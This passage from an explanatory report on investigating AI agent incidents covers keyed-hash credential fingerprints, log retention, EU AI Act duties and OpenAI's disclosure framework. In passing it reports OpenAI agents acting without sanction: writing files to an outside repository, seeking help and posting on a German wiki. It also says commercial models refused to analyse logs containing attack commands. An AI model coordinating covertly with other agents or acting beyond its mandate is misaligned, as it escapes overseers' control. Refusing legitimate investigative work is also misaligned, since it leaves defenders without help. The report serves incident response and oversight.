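Neither company had to hand over the text of the agents' messages to share these details. Hugging Face's post of 16 July didn't include the storage account or the repository's address. If Hugging Face had sent them privately to the large AI developers that day, OpenAI would probably have recognised its own address and could have begun its full response three days earlier.

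### What to share and how long to keep it

Companies could begin by sharing only identifiers: times, network addresses, account names, task and trace IDs, and fingerprints of stolen credentials. A fingerprint is a hash computed with a secret key that the two companies agree on:

fingerprint = H(secret key, credential)

If both companies hold the same stolen credential, their fingerprints match, and neither has to send the credential itself. The companies' shared key prevents an outsider who obtains the list of fingerprints from testing guesses against it. This method works well for long random credentials but is less safe for names or prices, because either company could compute the fingerprint of every likely value and see which one matches.

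The two companies should share the full text of messages only when identifiers match, and only for the tasks concerned. The privacy objection to wider sharing is strong, because messages between agents can contain names, bank details or medical facts about people who don't know that a log exists. Sharing could also expose trade secrets, since even without the text, the number and timing of invoice checks could reveal how much a manufacturer buys. If the companies compete, sharing prices could breach competition law. An auditor they both trust could match the identifiers and return only the records that belong to the incident.

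Hugging Face used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own servers, which also kept credentials in-house. A company that expects to investigate agents should have such a model ready before an incident.

Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can erase the start of an incident. OpenAI's agents wrote their first file to the repository on 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. A 30-day limit would have removed the first request for help, from 12 May, before even the earlier alert of 27 June. The posts on the German wiki also began about three months before outside researchers found them. Based on these two cases, a reasonable starting point would be to keep identifiers for six months and message text for three. An alarm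 should suspend deletion of logs for the agents involved, and any access to the message text should be logged.

### Legal duties and official advice

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duties on logging. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The lender's scoring agent from the first section would probably fall under the rules if it assessed individuals, but an agent that only checks invoices between companies probably wouldn't.

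The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never released the main model behind the July attack, so it is unclear how far the reporting duty covered that case.

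Another gap is that the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, whereas unsanctioned coordination can be harmless. Similarly, OpenAI left the German wiki activity undisclosed because it didn't consider this a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

Private companies don't have to follow guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. This includes its general guide to incident response, revised in April 2025, which covers preparation, detection, response and recovery, and its 2026 concept paper on agent identity. In August 2024, Australia's cyber agency and its partners in the US, the UK and other countries published *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*, which recommends central logs protected against tampering. It predates A2A and MCP, so companies have to work out for themselves how it applies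 to delegation chains.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI said in September that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed for disclosing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI introduced its own voluntary framework. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the targets as six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly when they involve third parties. That exception is understandable, but it could delay public notice of the cases in which another company most needs to check its logs, so private notice to affected companies shouldn't wait for public disclosure.

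Authorities can also require a company to preserve or hand over information after an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that several US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. A company under subpoena has to suspend its normal deletion schedule for the records the subpoena covers.
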